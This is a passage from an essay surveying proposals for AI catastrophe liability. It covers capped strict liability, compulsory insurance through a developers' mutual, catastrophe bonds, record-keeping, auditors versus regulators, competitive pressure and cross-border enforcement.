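Trout's proposal in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* would replace the uncertain cost of a lawsuit with a certain annual bill. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. As with nuclear power, only the developer would be liable, and the law would cap the amount it owed. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less.

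Trout's later version would require only a few leading developers to buy insurance, but each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as a biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not meet this requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, and Trout expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

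The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make ordinary insurers offer the cover jointly at a higher price. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does, and would have reason to fund safety research because it would have to pay for accidents that the research could prevent. Trout wants developers to be strictly liable because, under negligence, higher safety standards would expose more of the insurer's customers to claims, so a monopoly insurer might try to keep the standards low.

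Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but reports that it did not fund the research. Trout wrote the 2024 proposal as an independent researcher.

The mutual's main weakness is that its cover is small relative to the possible losses. Cover of $2 billion is 0.02% of a $10 trillion loss, so the mutual would have a strong incentive to prevent a catastrophe but little incentive to limit its severity. Trout answers that precautions against insurable disasters should also reduce uninsurable ones. That is plausible for better protection against model theft, but less convincing for a model that causes no harm until it is capable of causing a great deal.

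Weil would also require insurance, in amounts that rise with an AI model's dangerous abilities, but he opposes the cap. He thinks the Price-Anderson approach makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He argues that regulators know how to keep reactors safe, but nobody can yet keep arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a developer can pay, so a legal cap set well above its assets, with insurance to match, would put more money at stake. The $2 billion minimum would not do that for a large developer.

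California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages. Unless that law changed, compulsory insurance there could not cover Weil's charge for uninsurable risk.

Other schemes are meant to cover losses above the insurers' limit. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout would have the government cover what insurers can't and charge developers a fee for each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a survey that paid more for answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would exclude each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

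Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because many already have insurance against injury and could pay for the same cover again through higher prices. This objection is good for everyday accidents but weaker for catastrophes. Existing policies commonly exclude war, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure, so strict liability would duplicate little of the cover people already have.

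### Written evidence or direct control

Kierans and colleagues would start by having companies document how they looked for dangers, which risks they accepted and why. US courts can use voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, so a framework that no law enforces may still matter in a negligence case. Aviation offers a model, because developers of aircraft software must keep records that regulators can trace from the original requirements to the finished code. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records would also reduce careful companies' liability and help them get insurance.

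But careful records can also incriminate a company. Decades later, Beech's critics used its 1958 study of what an ordinary tail would cost, and lawyers investigating data breaches often prefer no written report. Voluntary record-keeping would therefore attract the companies with least to hide. Compulsory records would be more useful, provided that an outsider read them and could act on them, since Boeing's own files contained plenty of evidence about MCAS before the first crash.

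If developers choose who checks them, they might choose someone lenient. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to proposals for private auditors that compete for developers' business, and would rather rely on insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk. Steamboat inspection under the 1838 law had the problem Weil sees in private auditors, and the Hartford company was largely a solution to it. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring.

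Other researchers would rely mainly on regulators. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom Weil's article replied, see lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They doubt that lawsuits can deal with very large harms, and they worry that the law changes slowly and that overconfident developers will ignore the threat of being sued. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could judge how safe each AI developer is.

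Trout answers that a government agency would lack the same knowledge, and that even crude premiums would discourage reckless growth, as in cyber insurance. Weil adds that regulators have to write rules before they see how a model fails. He also argues that no rules would make an arbitrarily capable model safe, except a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability.

Regulators don't always need to know the fix, though. The NRC closed Peach Bottom within a week of hearing about the sleeping operators, and left the company to work out how to run the plant properly. A regulator with similar powers over AI could stop a release until the developer answered its questions. If the harm might be irreversible, this gives the regulator a large advantage over a court, which has to wait for an injury. But the regulator might ask for proof that nobody can supply, and so ban useful models, or it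 might accept weak proof because it can't tell weak proof from strong.

### Competitors and other countries

All these proposals slow developers down or cost them money, and a developer that falls behind may lose far more. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 80 times its 2024 revenue, which makes sense only if they expect the winners to earn enormous sums. A manager in that position may worry more about a competitor's next model than about a lawsuit that might never come.

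A common rule like the boiler code deals with part of this problem, but competition can still reduce the benefit. In a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues (2022), included in Hatz's review, safety work can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. This resembles Sam Peltzman's argument that drivers in safer cars would drive faster. The model also suggests that the danger is greatest when competitors are closely matched. This result is theoretical, however, and later studies of car safety found that drivers offset only a little of the benefit.

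National borders are a harder problem. Weil warns that strict liability in one country could push development to another, and that victims might never collect from a foreign developer with no local assets. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local patients can probably sue the company, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes them anything.

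Governments do have some power over outside companies that want to sell in their territory. Massachusetts could apply its boiler rules to a manufacturer in Ohio, and the European Union can fine an American AI developer that sells there. This power doesn't help much with models that anyone can download, or with a government's own systems. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and Weil thinks officials respond more to politics than to damages.

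Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's court judgments, but concedes it may not be feasible. Tran expects rivalry between states to limit any international fund for victims. The nuclear record is a little more encouraging, since the United States shared some safety technology with its rivals. Jeffrey Ding (2024), whose study Hatz also reviews, found that sharing the more complex technologies required close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI developers would face the same risk if explaining how they keep a model safe also revealed how they built it.
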